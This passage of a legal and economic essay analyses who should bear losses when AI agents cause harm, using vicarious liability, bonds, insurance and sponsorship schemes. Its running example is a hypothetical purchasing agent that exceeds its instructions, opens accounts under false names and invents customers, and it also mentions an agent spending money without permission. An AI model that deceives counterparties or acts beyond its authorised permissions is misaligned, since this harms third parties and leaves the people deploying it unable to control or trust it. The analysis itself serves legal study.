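Several scholars would compare error rates instead. Suppose human buyers cause a loss like the packer's once in 2,000 months of work, this AI agent once in 100, and rival purchasing agents once in 50. The AI agent causes the loss twenty times as often as a human but half as often as its competitors, so the choice of comparison decides the case. Ramakrishnan argues that there is often no principled way to choose. The comparison could be limited to AI agents built on the same kind of model, with the same computing power, or doing the same task. If a vendor added the tools, it is unclear why its work should set the standard for the developer. There may be no suitable human or machine to compare with a general assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down.

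Judging a model's negligence by comparing it with human professionals can also become circular. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate is the profession's error rate, so by definition the model is never negligent.

Another difficulty is that error rates measure a product over time, while negligence law normally judges conduct on one occasion. A human buyer who deceives a supplier is liable even if her record over the previous twenty years is spotless. Under a test based on error rates, an AI agent that deceives suppliers slightly less often than people do would never commit a wrong. Such a test may be a sensible way to decide whether to put the software on the market, but it does little to help the packer.

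Courts could drop the standard and make the distributor pay for any harm the AI agent causes, which would be strict liability. The comparison with employees would then no longer matter. The distributor would also have to pay for harm that an employer would not have to pay for if a human employee had caused it. For example, if the AI agent honestly outbids a rival distributor for the last good strawberries, the rival suffers a loss, but a human buyer who did the same would have done nothing wrong.

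The packer can avoid most of this if it alleges deceit, because deceit has no statistical baseline. But deceit requires knowledge and intention, and scholars disagree about whether software can have them. Ramakrishnan thinks it can, because an AI agent that pursues ends in the service of its goals has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), think that current AI programs lack intentions as humans have them, and that legal tests that require intention could therefore let the programs' users escape liability. They want the law to use objective standards, either by ascribing intentions to the program or by judging its conduct from the outside, so that a company doesn't owe less care when it replaces a person with a program.

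Daniel Gervais and John Nay also prefer to infer intention from conduct. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their paper as proposing that a court would consider how far the system went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design invited reliance, how opaque it was, and where it was deployed. The AI agent that emptied the packer's cold store went far beyond its instructions and kept opening accounts until nothing was left to reserve. No court has adopted these factors as a test, but they give the packer's lawyers something they could prove from the activity log, which a dispute about consciousness would not.

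### When an unexpected action falls outside the job

By the test for human employees, an act can fall within the AI agent's job even if nobody expected it. The distributor authorised the agent to reserve strawberries, and using false names was an unauthorised way of doing that, just as blocking a rival's bus is an unauthorised way of driving a bus. The false reservations also served the distributor's purposes, at least until it found cheaper fruit, because they kept other buyers away while the price fell. A human buyer who did this would probably have been acting within the scope of her employment in both England and the United States.

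Ramakrishnan gives a harder case, in which a user sends an AI agent to buy party supplies and the agent gets into an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. Treating that fraud as part of the job would stretch the doctrine a long way. Similarly, the distributor's AI agent might break into the packer's computers and use them to mine cryptocurrency for an account that nobody at the distributor knows about. That conduct is unrelated to buying fruit and looks like a frolic.

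But the frolic rule has a different effect when applied to AI agents. If a human driver takes the van to the seaside and causes an accident, the victim can still sue the driver, who at least has wages and perhaps insurance. If an AI agent goes on a frolic, the victim has nobody to sue unless some company was itself at fault. The rule would therefore divide losses between the company and the victim, rather than between employer and employee, and the victim would be more likely to bear them the stranger the agent's conduct was.

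The economic reading suggests a better answer. Sykes's test excludes the buyer's weekend fight because she would have been just as likely to get into it without her job. But the AI agent wouldn't have mined cryptocurrency on the packer's computers, or done anything else there, if the distributor hadn't deployed it. On this view, nearly all the harm that a deployed AI agent does is a cost of deploying it. The exceptions mostly involve outsiders, such as a criminal who takes control of the software and would otherwise have attacked the packer some other way. A court that follows the Restatement's wording, which depends on what the employee intends, would have trouble reaching this result, but a legislature could define the job as the whole period of deployment.

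### Proposals for software that acts like an employee

*Employed Algorithms* (2023), by Mihailis Diamantis, makes the most direct use of employment law. It proposes that a company should count as employing an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefit from it. The company would then answer for the algorithm's harms as it would for a human employee's. A distributor that replaced its buyers with software would keep the liability it had before, which removes one advantage of automation. The distributor clearly employs the AI agent under this test. The vendor might too, if it keeps control of the software after the sale and takes a fee on every purchase.

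Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar result from a theory of fairness, in which tort law repairs wrongs between two parties and so needs a wrongful act connected to the victim's loss. When a machine that learns does something its makers and users couldn't foresee, there may be no wrongful human act, and the harm is legally like a lightning strike. Huberman proposes making autonomous machines "pure legal agents". The law would recognise that a machine can commit a wrong on its deployer's behalf, without giving it rights, property or personhood. The deployer would be liable for wrongs in the course of the deployment. Huberman is concerned with physical machines, such as cars and surgical robots, that injure people or damage property, so the packer's lawyers would have to extend the theory to software that causes financial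 loss.

These two proposals change what counts as a worker. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that the law of negligence and defective products can handle most of the problem with a few adjustments. Courts have long dealt with uncertain causation in cases about patients who might or might not have recovered with better treatment, so they have experience with the difficulty scholars often raise about proving what caused an AI system's output. Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants in American law, because a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. If the vendor had trained its AI agent on the records of a trader who routinely used dummy accounts, the packer could point to the data and wouldn't have to show that the vendor should have noticed the problem. However,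 American product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, so the packer would first have to argue that rotten strawberries count as damaged property.

*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) offers the most detailed recent scheme, which sorts cases by how the human and the AI agent divided the planning. If a person controls every step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. Yao counts planning as joint if the person sets the goal and the AI agent works out the means, or if the person carries out an AI's recommendation, as when a lawyer files a brief with citations a chatbot invented. If the AI agent abandons the person's goal for one of its own, Yao calls this autonomous drift.

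Courts would classify the step that caused the harm, using a log of everything the AI agent did. They would ask whether a person had set a goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it was high-risk and taken without confirmation. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Sponsorship is a way of getting into Davos, so this is joint planning with an unauthorised means. The strawberry case falls into the same class, because reserving all the fruit was a way of buying some of it cheaply.

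For joint planning of this kind, Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor. The user chose the result but not the methods, so liability should generally fall on whoever built the agent without suitable limits, though a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority may share the blame. For drift, Yao borrows the frolic rule to end the user's liability, but would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design. This at least closes the gap that the frolic rule alone would leave.

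The comparison with contractors seems right for a consumer who can't see or change how an assistant works, but it fits the distributor badly. The legal test is whether the employer has the right to control the work, even if it never uses that right, and the distributor could have dictated every step or taken away the agent's power to open accounts. An AI agent has no business of its own to protect from interference, unlike a haulage firm, which can refuse to let its customers choose the route. Treating agents as contractors would also reward companies for giving vague instructions.

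Yao's answer to the problem of standards is more useful. Yao defines a "Reasonable Agent" as one that asks for confirmation before high-risk acts, shows how uncertain it is, regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keeps records that nobody can secretly alter. A court can establish whether these features existed without deciding whether the software behaved carelessly. If the company that controlled the log can't produce it, the court may assume that the log would have counted against the company. Yao accepts that nobody has tested the scheme against real judgments, and that users may start clicking "confirm" out of habit. For example, a head of purchasing who sees fifty requests a day might well have approved a few new accounts for strawberries without checking them.

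### Should the company's own conduct be the test?

Ramakrishnan objects to looking for a wrong by the machine. The article is mainly about developers, and its central claim is that a court should ask whether the developer behaved reasonably in releasing a model that might act dangerously. Whether the model itself behaved reasonably can be irrelevant. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it looked the mushroom up in a faulty encyclopaedia that its developer had supplied. The chatbot had good reason to trust the encyclopaedia, so it was not careless, and under the approach Ramakrishnan rejects, the developer has no wrong to answer for. If the chatbot had invented the same answer, the developer would have a wrong to answer for. It is hard to see why the developer's liability should depend on where the chatbot got its answer.

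Vicarious liability also does not cover a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the model no longer acts for the developer once strangers are running it on their own computers. Deployers such as the distributor do keep control, though, and the law could keep ordinary negligence alongside vicarious liability, as it does for human employers. Ramakrishnan accepts that the two can coexist but argues that adding vicarious liability distorts the choice of precautions.

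For example, suppose the distributor can reduce the chance of a false reservation to 0.2% a month either by having the AI agent retrained or by having an employee approve new accounts. In both cases, the average remaining harm is $4,000 a month. If the retrained agent's remaining errors look like honest mistakes, a court finds no wrong and the distributor pays nothing. With human approval, the agent is still reckless, so any error the employee misses is a wrong by the agent, and the distributor pays. The distributor will therefore prefer retraining, even if approval costs less.

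A court could reduce this distortion by judging the distributor's whole purchasing system, including the employee. Ramakrishnan considers a version of this for a developer with several chatbots. A user tells one chatbot about suicidal thoughts and a week later gets dangerous information from another, which has no record of the earlier conversation. Treating both as one agent would solve the problem, but Ramakrishnan finds this strained and asks why a developer with one website should face more liability than a developer with two. The objection is weaker for a company like the distributor, which runs one system for one purpose. Employers of humans face a milder form of this distortion, and few people would abolish their liability for that reason.

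Ramakrishnan also concedes that vicarious liability could help people who suffer purely financial loss, an advantage that matters more to the packer than any of these objections. American negligence law, like English law, generally gives no remedy for such loss between strangers. If a stock trader carelessly lets a parrot escape and it starts saying plausible things about the markets, anyone who loses money by following its advice has no claim against the trader. A developer whose carelessly tested model defrauds people is currently in the same position. Vicarious liability for the model's "intentional torts" would fill much of this gap, though it wouldn't reach a testing firm that missed the problem or a company that supplied bad training data.

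For that reason Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law. Developers would owe a duty to guard against financial and emotional harm when their models behave in ways closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. If a model did so, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This is attractive, but a court would still have to compare machines with people. It would have to decide, for example, whether opening accounts under false names is closely analogous to fraud, which is also the main question it would face under vicarious liability.

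The proposals differ most in what happens when no company did anything unreasonable.

| Proposal | Who might pay the packer? | What would the packer have to show? | Who bears the loss if every company took reasonable care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantis | The distributor, and perhaps the vendor | The AI agent did what would be a wrong by a human employee | The company that employs the AI agent |
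| Huberman | The distributor | The AI agent committed a wrong in the course of its deployment | The distributor |
| Herbosch | Whichever company was negligent or supplied a defective product | Carelessness or a defect | The packer, unless there was a manufacturing defect |
| Yao | Mainly the vendor or developer | The AI agent took a high-risk step without suitable safeguards | The packer, if the safeguards were in place |
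| Ramakrishnan | The developer, or another careless supplier | Conduct closely analogous to serious wrongdoing, from which a jury may infer carelessness | The packer |

The proposals by Diamantis and Huberman would thus affect how much the distributor uses the AI agent, as well as how carefully. The other three mostly address care, and the case for them is stronger where an AI agent brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it, because full liability could then discourage its use too much. A purchasing agent that saves the distributor a few cents a kilogram doesn't seem to bring such benefits.

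## Guarantees, bonds and insurance

A distributor with $300,000 in the bank won't pay $10,000 a month for checks under any liability rule, because it can't lose more than it has. One remedy is to require it to find a richer party to back its obligations before it does business. This arrangement, called a guarantee or suretyship, involves three parties: a principal who owes a duty (the distributor), an obligee who can demand performance (the packer), and a surety who promises the obligee to pay up to a fixed sum if the principal fails. The document that contains the promise is called a bond.

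For a $500,000 bond like the one the packer's website might have required, the bonding company would charge a premium and perhaps take a claim on the distributor's lorries as collateral. If it had to pay the packer, it would demand the same sum from the distributor. A bonding company that chooses its clients well expects to recover most of what it pays out, so it is more like a bank than an insurer.

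An insurer pools premiums from many policyholders and uses them to pay for a fairly predictable number of losses. It may seek repayment from another party who was at fault, such as the vendor, but it normally can't recover the money from the policyholder. With a bond, the distributor still bears the loss, up to what it can pay. Full insurance at a fixed price removes that loss and creates what economists call moral hazard, since a distributor that skips the checks saves $10,000 a month and loses nothing when its AI agent causes harm.

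Sureties have sometimes had to produce a person rather than pay money. Under frankpledge, in medieval England, most men had to belong to a group of about ten called a tithing. If one of them committed a crime, the others had to produce him for trial or pay a fine. Bail worked in a similar way. *Asymmetric Subsidies and the Bail Crisis* (Duffy and Hynes, 2021) quotes the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a bailed man was still legally in custody and that his sureties were "his keepers".

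Roman law had a way to limit a sponsor's losses. A slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with. People who dealt with the slave could generally claim against the owner only up to the value of the fund, unless the owner had authorised the deal or profited from it. This meant they knew roughly how much they could recover, and the owner knew the most he or she could lose.

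### Commercial bail and the bounty hunter

The best evidence on whether sureties change behaviour comes from American criminal courts. A judge may release a defendant before trial on only a promise to return, known as release on own recognizance, or may set bail of, say, $10,000. In most states the defendant can then pay a fee to a bond dealer, who promises to pay the court the full sum if the defendant doesn't appear.

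Critics have long argued that a defendant who never gets the fee back has no reason to appear. Helland and Tabarrok (2004) reply in *The Fugitive* that a defendant who runs also owes the dealer the whole bond. Since many defendants have no money, dealers take collateral and ask relatives to sign as well, so a mother may lose her house if her son runs. Dealers also remind clients of court dates and make some of them check in. If a client disappears, the dealer usually has 90 to 180 days to find him before the court takes the money. Dealers told researchers that they need 95% of their clients to appear in court just to break even.

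Helland and Tabarrok found, in court records from large American counties between 1988 and 1996, that 26% of defendants released on their own recognizance missed at least one court date, compared with 17% of those with a commercial bond. But judges don't grant bail at random, and bond dealers can refuse clients, so the people with bonds may have been more likely to appear anyway. When courts ordered crowded jails to let people out, and judges and dealers had little say in who went free, 45% failed to appear, which shows how much selection matters.

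To deal with this, Helland and Tabarrok estimated each defendant's probability of receiving each type of release, based on the charge, criminal record, past failures to appear, age, sex, county and year. They then paired defendants with almost identical probabilities who had received different types of release. In these pairs, a commercial bond reduced the rate of missed court dates by 7.3 percentage points compared with release on own recognizance, and by 3.9 points compared with a deposit bond. Under a deposit bond, the defendant pays the court up to 10% of the bail and gets most of it back for appearing.

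The difference was larger among people who had already missed a date. About 32% of those released on their own recognizance were still missing a year later, against 21% of those with commercial bonds, and the gap grew to 17 points when similar defendants were matched. Defendants who had put up the whole bail in cash were about as likely to appear as those with commercial bonds, but 40% of those who failed to appear were still missing after a year. This suggests that having money at stake made defendants more likely to appear, and that bond dealers got more of the absentees back because they pursued them.

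Matching can only remove differences that appear in the records. A judge might notice that a defendant came to court with an employer and relatives, which the data don't show. Helland and Tabarrok tested for such hidden differences by comparing how often matched defendants were arrested for another crime, assuming that the type of release doesn't affect this. They found almost no difference between defendants released on commercial bonds and those released on their own recognizance. They also looked at people who were arrested again after being released on their own recognizance. Of the 191 released on their own recognizance a second time, 8% became fugitives from the first charge. Of the 134 released the second time on a commercial bond, fewer than 2% did. That is only about two people, so this comparison is weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the other results.

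### When the pledge made no difference

In February 2018 Philadelphia's new district attorney announced that his office would stop asking for cash bail for 25 less serious offences, which made up nearly two-thirds of the city's cases. Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, compared 22,589 cases from just before and just after the change, using offences not on the list to account for other trends. Release without conditions became 11 percentage points more common for the listed offences. The share of people in jail didn't change, because most of those who benefited would otherwise have paid a small deposit or accepted supervision. The researchers could therefore measure how those conditions affected people who would have been free either way.

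Missed court dates and new charges stayed the same after the reform, so cash bail had apparently not been preventing either. For the offences where the reform reduced cash bail but hardly affected supervision, Ouss and Stevenson could rule out that dropping bail raised either rate by more than one or two percentage points.

This design is more convincing than matching because a policy change on a known date affected who got bail, so judges' private impressions matter less. The result also casts some doubt on the earlier study's smaller estimates, including its finding that even a deposit bond reduced missed court dates by about 3 points. But the two studies tested different things. Philadelphia had few bond dealers. Without the reform, a typical defendant it affected would have paid the court $500 or less, and only the police would have looked for a defendant who didn't appear. Missing court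 was already a crime that could lead to jail. Some people also miss court because they forget or can't manage their time, and Ouss and Stevenson cite an experiment in which text-message reminders cut missed appearances by 21%. The result doesn't cover everyone, because magistrates still set money bail in 30% of the eligible cases.

Guarantees among borrowers show a similar pattern. The Green Bank of Caraga, in the Philippines, made small loans to women with businesses, in groups of five whose members had to cover each other's missed payments. *Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2009) reports two randomised trials at the bank. In the first, the bank randomly chose about half of its 169 lending centres on the island of Leyte and told the borrowers there that each would now be responsible only for her own loan. Existing borrowers had already screened one another when they joined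 under the old rules, so the trial tested the guarantee's effect after that screening.

Over three years, default didn't rise overall. The trial could rule out an increase of more than about 2 percentage points in the share of existing borrowers who still owed money 30 days after their loans were due. Borrowers in the converted centres knew less about who had missed payments, so they had apparently stopped watching each other. The converted centres also attracted more new clients and were less likely to close. But among borrowers with weak social ties to their group, those in converted centres defaulted more than those who kept the guarantee.

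The second trial assigned new villages to group or individual liability from the start, and repayment again didn't differ. But the bank's staff spent about 90 more minutes a week collecting and monitoring at each centre without group liability. Some were also unwilling to lend in certain villages without guarantors. In both trials, borrowers still repaid in public at weekly meetings, where a woman who missed a payment would be embarrassed in front of her neighbours.

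So the guarantee added little where bank staff and public meetings already did the same job, and more where a borrower had few friends at the meetings. Commercial bail made a large difference because the bond dealer did work that the police mostly didn't do, and would lose a lot of money by not doing it. A pledge seems to make a difference when it pays somebody capable to do work that would otherwise go undone. A small deposit from a distributor that doesn't know its AI agent is about to invent customers would probably do as little as a $500 deposit did in Philadelphia. A bonding company that tests the software, reads the logs and can suspend the AI agent would be more like the bond dealer.

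### How large a bond would have to be

As before, the checks cost c = $10,000 a month and reduce the monthly chance of a false reservation from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 0.2%. If the distributor loses a bond of size B whenever its AI agent makes a false reservation, and has nothing else to lose, the checks are worth buying when they save it more than they cost:

(p₀ − p₁) · B > c

The bond must therefore exceed c / (p₀ − p₁), which is $10,000 / 0.008, or $1.25 million. Suppose the AI agent earns the distributor $15,000 a month more than buying by telephone would.

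| Bond | Average monthly cost without checks | With checks | What the distributor does | What the packer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | Uses the AI agent without checks | $500,000 |
| $1.25 million | $12,500 | $12,500 | Is indifferent; any larger bond makes it buy the checks | $1.25 million |
| $1.5 million | $15,000 | $13,000 | Uses the AI agent with checks | $1.5 million |
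| $2 million | $20,000 | $14,000 | Uses the AI agent with checks | The whole loss |

A bond just over $1.25 million is thus enough for deterrence, but it leaves the packer $750,000 short. It also leads the distributor to use the AI agent slightly too much. If the agent earns $13,000 a month but costs all parties a combined $14,000 even with the checks, the distributor should stop using it. With a $1.25 million bond, the distributor pays only $12,500 of that cost and keeps using the agent. Only a $2 million bond makes it bear the full cost.

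The formula doesn't include the size of the harm. If the AI agent could cause a loss of $200 million, a $1.25 million bond would still make the same checks worth buying, but it would not give the distributor enough reason to buy the more expensive precautions that so large a loss would justify. For example, a second test that cost $50,000 a month and cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1% would prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a month, but would save the distributor only $1,250 a month.

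A deposit also ties up money. If the distributor deposits $1.25 million that could have earned 6% a year elsewhere, it loses $6,250 a month. This raises its total monthly cost, including checks, to $18,750, so it stops using an AI agent that was worth $15,000 a month to it and worth having on balance. A bonding company avoids this problem because it pays only after a loss and can use the same capital to back many clients.

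A $2 million bond can also help the distributor that has only $300,000. After a loss, the bonding company can recover at most $300,000 from the distributor and must bear the other $1.7 million. Leaving aside its expenses and profit, it has to charge $17,000 a month without checks but only $3,400 with them. Including the cost of the checks and the average cost of repaying the bonding company, the distributor's monthly total is $20,000 without checks and $14,000 with them, the same as for a distributor that could pay for the whole loss itself.

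This depends on the bonding company knowing whether the checks are done. If it can't tell and charges $17,000 either way, the checks save the distributor only $2,400 a month in average repayments, so the distributor skips them. A bonding company that collects its fee without finding out whether the checks are done still ensures that the packer gets paid, but doesn't make the AI agent any safer.

### Stakes and the digital peculium

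Several recent proposals would have AI agents, or the companies that provide them, put up money before the agents act. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* revives the peculium for this purpose. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it may do, and an outsider could look up the fund before dealing with the agent.

The cap on liability is the dangerous part of the Roman model. A distributor with $5 million that is strictly liable for everything buys the checks. If the law limited its liability to a digital peculium of $500,000, it would stop buying them, because they would save it only $4,000 a month. A fund like this makes sense as a minimum, on top of whatever else the sponsor owes. Using it as a cap would help the victims of poor sponsors a little, but it would also reduce what rich sponsors have to pay.

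*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a working design for such a fund. The provider of an AI agent makes a written promise that a computer can test, such as that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list, and commits money to back it. Software records what the AI agent does, and the provider publishes digital fingerprints of the record as the agent works so that nobody can change it undetected. A user who thinks the AI agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts up a smaller bond, which presumably discourages frivolous claims. A verifier checks that the record matches the fingerprints and uses it to test whether the AI agent kept the promise. If the claim succeeds, the fund pays the user.

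This could be much quicker than a lawsuit, and it would suit some of what went wrong with the strawberries. A computer can test the promise "Open no account except in the owner's name" against a log, but "Reserve only fruit you mean to buy" is much harder to test because it depends on what the AI agent was planning at the time. The design lets users of an AI agent make claims, but the packer wasn't a user, so the promise would have to cover outsiders as well.

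*Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes collateral tied to a single job. An underwriter reviews the job, the business that offers the AI agent locks up an agreed sum, and an evaluator reviews the evidence afterwards. The business gets the sum back if the job went well or if the policy doesn't cover the failure. It may forfeit the money for a covered failure, such as an unauthorised transfer. This frees capital between jobs, which matters when a deposit is as expensive as the one above. The arrangement suits payments better than reservations, though, because a loss from a reservation can surface after the evaluation. The packer discovered its loss only weeks after the AI agent had finished.

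Other proposals would stake something besides money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) mentions deposits of computing time that an AI agent would forfeit for breaking a contract, but leaves the details to later work. *The Agent Economy* observes that AI agents start with no assets and suggests that they pledge their reputation, a public score based on past jobs. A lower score might warn others, but it doesn't compensate whoever the agent has already harmed.

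A stake can deter only a party that minds losing it. An AI agent has no relatives whose property a bond dealer could seize, and none of these designs comes with evidence that a model behaves better when it could lose computing time or a score. It is safer to assume that the stake deters the company that supplied it. In that case the calculation above applies, and most stakes a small business could afford to lock up would be well below $1.25 million.

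### Insurance for AI agents

A legislature could require anyone who deploys a purchasing agent to carry $2 million of liability insurance, much as most countries require drivers to be insured. The packer would then be paid even if the distributor had no assets. Whether the AI agent would also become safer depends on whether the premium reflects the distributor's checks on it. An insurer that can verify the checks would charge $4,000 a month with them and $20,000 without, so the distributor would buy them. An insurer that can't verify them would charge everyone $20,000. A distributor whose AI agent earns $15,000 a month would then go back to buying by telephone, and one whose AI agent earns $25,000 would use it without checks.

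Insurers often deal with moral hazard through a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. The bond formula applies here too. If the insurer can't verify the checks, the distributor will buy them only if the deductible exceeds $1.25 million, which most distributors couldn't pay. Compulsory insurance for AI agents therefore depends heavily on the insurer's ability to inspect.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a scheme that replaces liability with a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault. This is appealing for small losses. In one of Haykel's examples, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, which is too little to justify going to court. But if every deployer pays the same levy, a distributor saves no money by carrying out checks, so the fund would have to charge according to risk, as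 a good insurer does.

Some insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures, while others are withdrawing it. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found 14 policies or additions to policies written for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018 against performing worse as conditions change. Armilla, whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, is known more for covering invented answers and broader liability. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, and they warn that actual policy wording may be narrower.

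Most of the risk still falls under ordinary policies written without AI in mind. Insurers call this silent cover. Their experience with computer attacks suggests that it won't last. After the NotPetya attack of 2017 caused large losses under policies that didn't mention such attacks, Lloyd's told its insurers to either expressly include them or exclude them. The same is now happening with AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses drafted by Verisk that remove cover for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence".

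The distributor might therefore have a general liability policy that doesn't cover the strawberries. Even without an AI exclusion, the insurer could argue that inventing customers is deliberate fraud, which such policies usually exclude. The distributor would reply that no person at the company intended it. A policy written for AI agents could settle this question in advance, which is one of the better reasons to buy one.

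Such a policy is hard to price because insurers normally start from past claims, and a false reservation is rare even for a bad AI agent. An agent with a 1% chance of an incident each month has a 37% chance of going 100 months without one, and the vendor will have replaced the model several times by then. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, conclude that insurers should test AI agents directly and use the scores in place of a claims history. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and is likely to be optimistic about the market, but the argument against relying on old data seems right.

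Insurers don't yet seem to check very carefully how businesses manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents.

### Losses that nobody can cover

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 distributors that all run the checks, and each has a 0.2% chance a month of causing a $2 million loss. The insurer expects two claims a month and collects $4 million in monthly premiums to pay for them. If the losses are independent, reserves of $20 million are plenty, because they cover ten claims in a month and more than ten would occur about once in 10,000 years.

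Suppose instead that all 1,000 AI agents run on the same model and invent customers only when its developer releases a faulty update. The chance for each distributor is still 0.2% a month, so the fair premium is unchanged. But now all the agents fail together, about once every forty years on average, and 1,000 packers each lose $2 million in the same month. The insurer owes $2 billion and has $20 million, so each packer gets $20,000. A surety is no better off, because it would be demanding repayment from 1,000 distributors, many of which are bankrupt.

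Real portfolios probably lie between these extremes, but according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. At least one of them must therefore supply over a quarter. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only really new problem that AI poses for insurers. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from a supplier's mistake.

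An insurer could limit how many clients it accepts that use the same model, or it could exclude failures that begin with the model's developer, as Trout and colleagues recommend for the time being. The exclusion keeps the insurer solvent but leaves the packer unprotected when the distributor is least able to pay. Somebody would then have to hold the developer to account directly, and the developer may not have enough money either if its model fails everywhere at once.

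Some possible losses exceed the assets of any sponsor, surety or insurer. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe that causes $100 billion in direct damage. It could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers then withdrew cover in a panic, as they did for terrorism after September 2001. For such cases, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose their money if a catastrophe occurs, and government support as a last resort.

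The mutual partly resembles frankpledge, since each developer would pay for the others' failures and so have a reason to watch them. Developers also understand each other's models better than any outside insurer could. But even a mutual with $10 billion could pay only a tenth of a $100 billion loss. If the government covers the rest without charging developers for it, they have no financial reason to prevent that part of the harm. Precautions against losses this large would have to come from rules that apply before anyone releases the model, because nobody could pay enough afterwards.

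## Sponsored access: security clearances and AI agents at work

Governments decide in advance who may see their secrets rather than relying on damages, because no payment from a contractor could undo the leak of a weapon design. They also make the company that asks for access do much of the supervising. Some companies now control their AI agents' logins in a similar way.

### How an American company sponsors an employee

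The rules for contractors are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the US federal regulations, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). A company that wants to do classified work must be sponsored for a clearance by a government body or a contractor that already has one, and can't apply on its own. It can be sponsored only if it needs classified information to bid for a contract or carry one out. The government then checks the company's record of lawful conduct and how much influence foreigners have over it. The people who run the company's security must also qualify for clearances.

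Employees can't apply for a clearance on their own either, but a cleared company can sponsor them. According to the *FAQs* of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the company determines which jobs need access and at what level. It can sponsor someone it hasn't hired yet only if that person has accepted a written offer and will start within 30 days of getting the clearance. It must keep its requests to the minimum and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff for possible future needs.

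Government officials investigate the employee and decide whether to grant a clearance. The company can't grant, deny or revoke one, even if it has known the employee for twenty years. A clearance also doesn't give the employee access to every classified file. An engineer who works on one radar has no right to read classified files about another, because the company may share only what her work requires. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement before the company shares any classified information with her.

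Most of the sponsor's work comes after the clearance decision. The company trains the employee, inspects its own security at least once a year and disciplines people who break the rules. It must also report adverse information, meaning anything that suggests the employee may be unable to protect secrets or may be a threat. This duty continues after the employee leaves. The company may not report mere rumour, but an employee can't hold it liable for defamation for making a report the rules require. When a job no longer needs access, the company's security officer should end it.

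A company that can't or won't protect secrets may lose its own clearance. It must then return or dispose of all its classified material, so it can't continue classified contracts. The government can instead impose a milder penalty, called invalidation, which bars the company from winning new classified work but lets it finish existing contracts if the government customer agrees. These rules don't make the company pay for the damage if a well-supervised employee sells a secret anyway.

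### How much the sponsor has to lose

The threat of losing a privilege can deter a company even when the threat of damages doesn't. Suppose packers let the distributor's AI agent use their websites only while the distributor is a sponsor in good standing. As with a bond, the checks on the agent are worth buying only if the distributor stands to lose more than $1.25 million.

The distributor skips the checks, which cost $10,000 a month, if the penalty is a year without the AI agent. The agent earns it $15,000 a month more than buying by telephone, so it would lose at most $180,000. But if the packers would refuse to deal with it at all for a year, it would lose $1.8 million, because its fruit business makes $150,000 a month. The checks would then save it an average of $14,400 a month, so it would buy them. Even a distributor with only $300,000 in the bank would do so, because the penalty takes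 away future income that a court couldn't collect from a bankrupt company.

However, the packer whose strawberries rotted receives nothing. Such a large penalty may also be hard to use, because packers would lose a customer by excluding the distributor. Similarly, a navy might hesitate to revoke the clearance of the only company that can repair its submarines.

### Britain's visa sponsors

The British government takes away sponsors' privileges much more readily. An employer that wants to hire a skilled worker from abroad needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The employer offers the job and the Home Office decides on the visa. The employer must then pay the salary it promised, keep records, and report changes such as a worker who stops turning up. Lewis Silkin's *Skilled worker sponsor licence revocations at record levels* (2025) explains that an employer that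 loses its licence can't rejoin the register of sponsors for some time, and that its sponsored workers lose their permission to be in Britain.

In 2025 the Home Office revoked 3,100 licences for sponsoring workers, more than twice as many as in 2024, according to Natasha Chell in the *Law Gazette*. Suspensions rose from 1,693 to 3,416. Irwin Mitchell's *Sponsor licence revocations at an all-time high* (2026) counts 1,516 revocations in the last three months of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the Home Office took 3,257 enforcement actions against sponsors of skilled workers, which Latitude Law's *UK sponsor licence enforcement just hit a record* (2026) puts at about one for every 40 licence holders. That total may count some employers twice, because a suspension can lead to a revocation.

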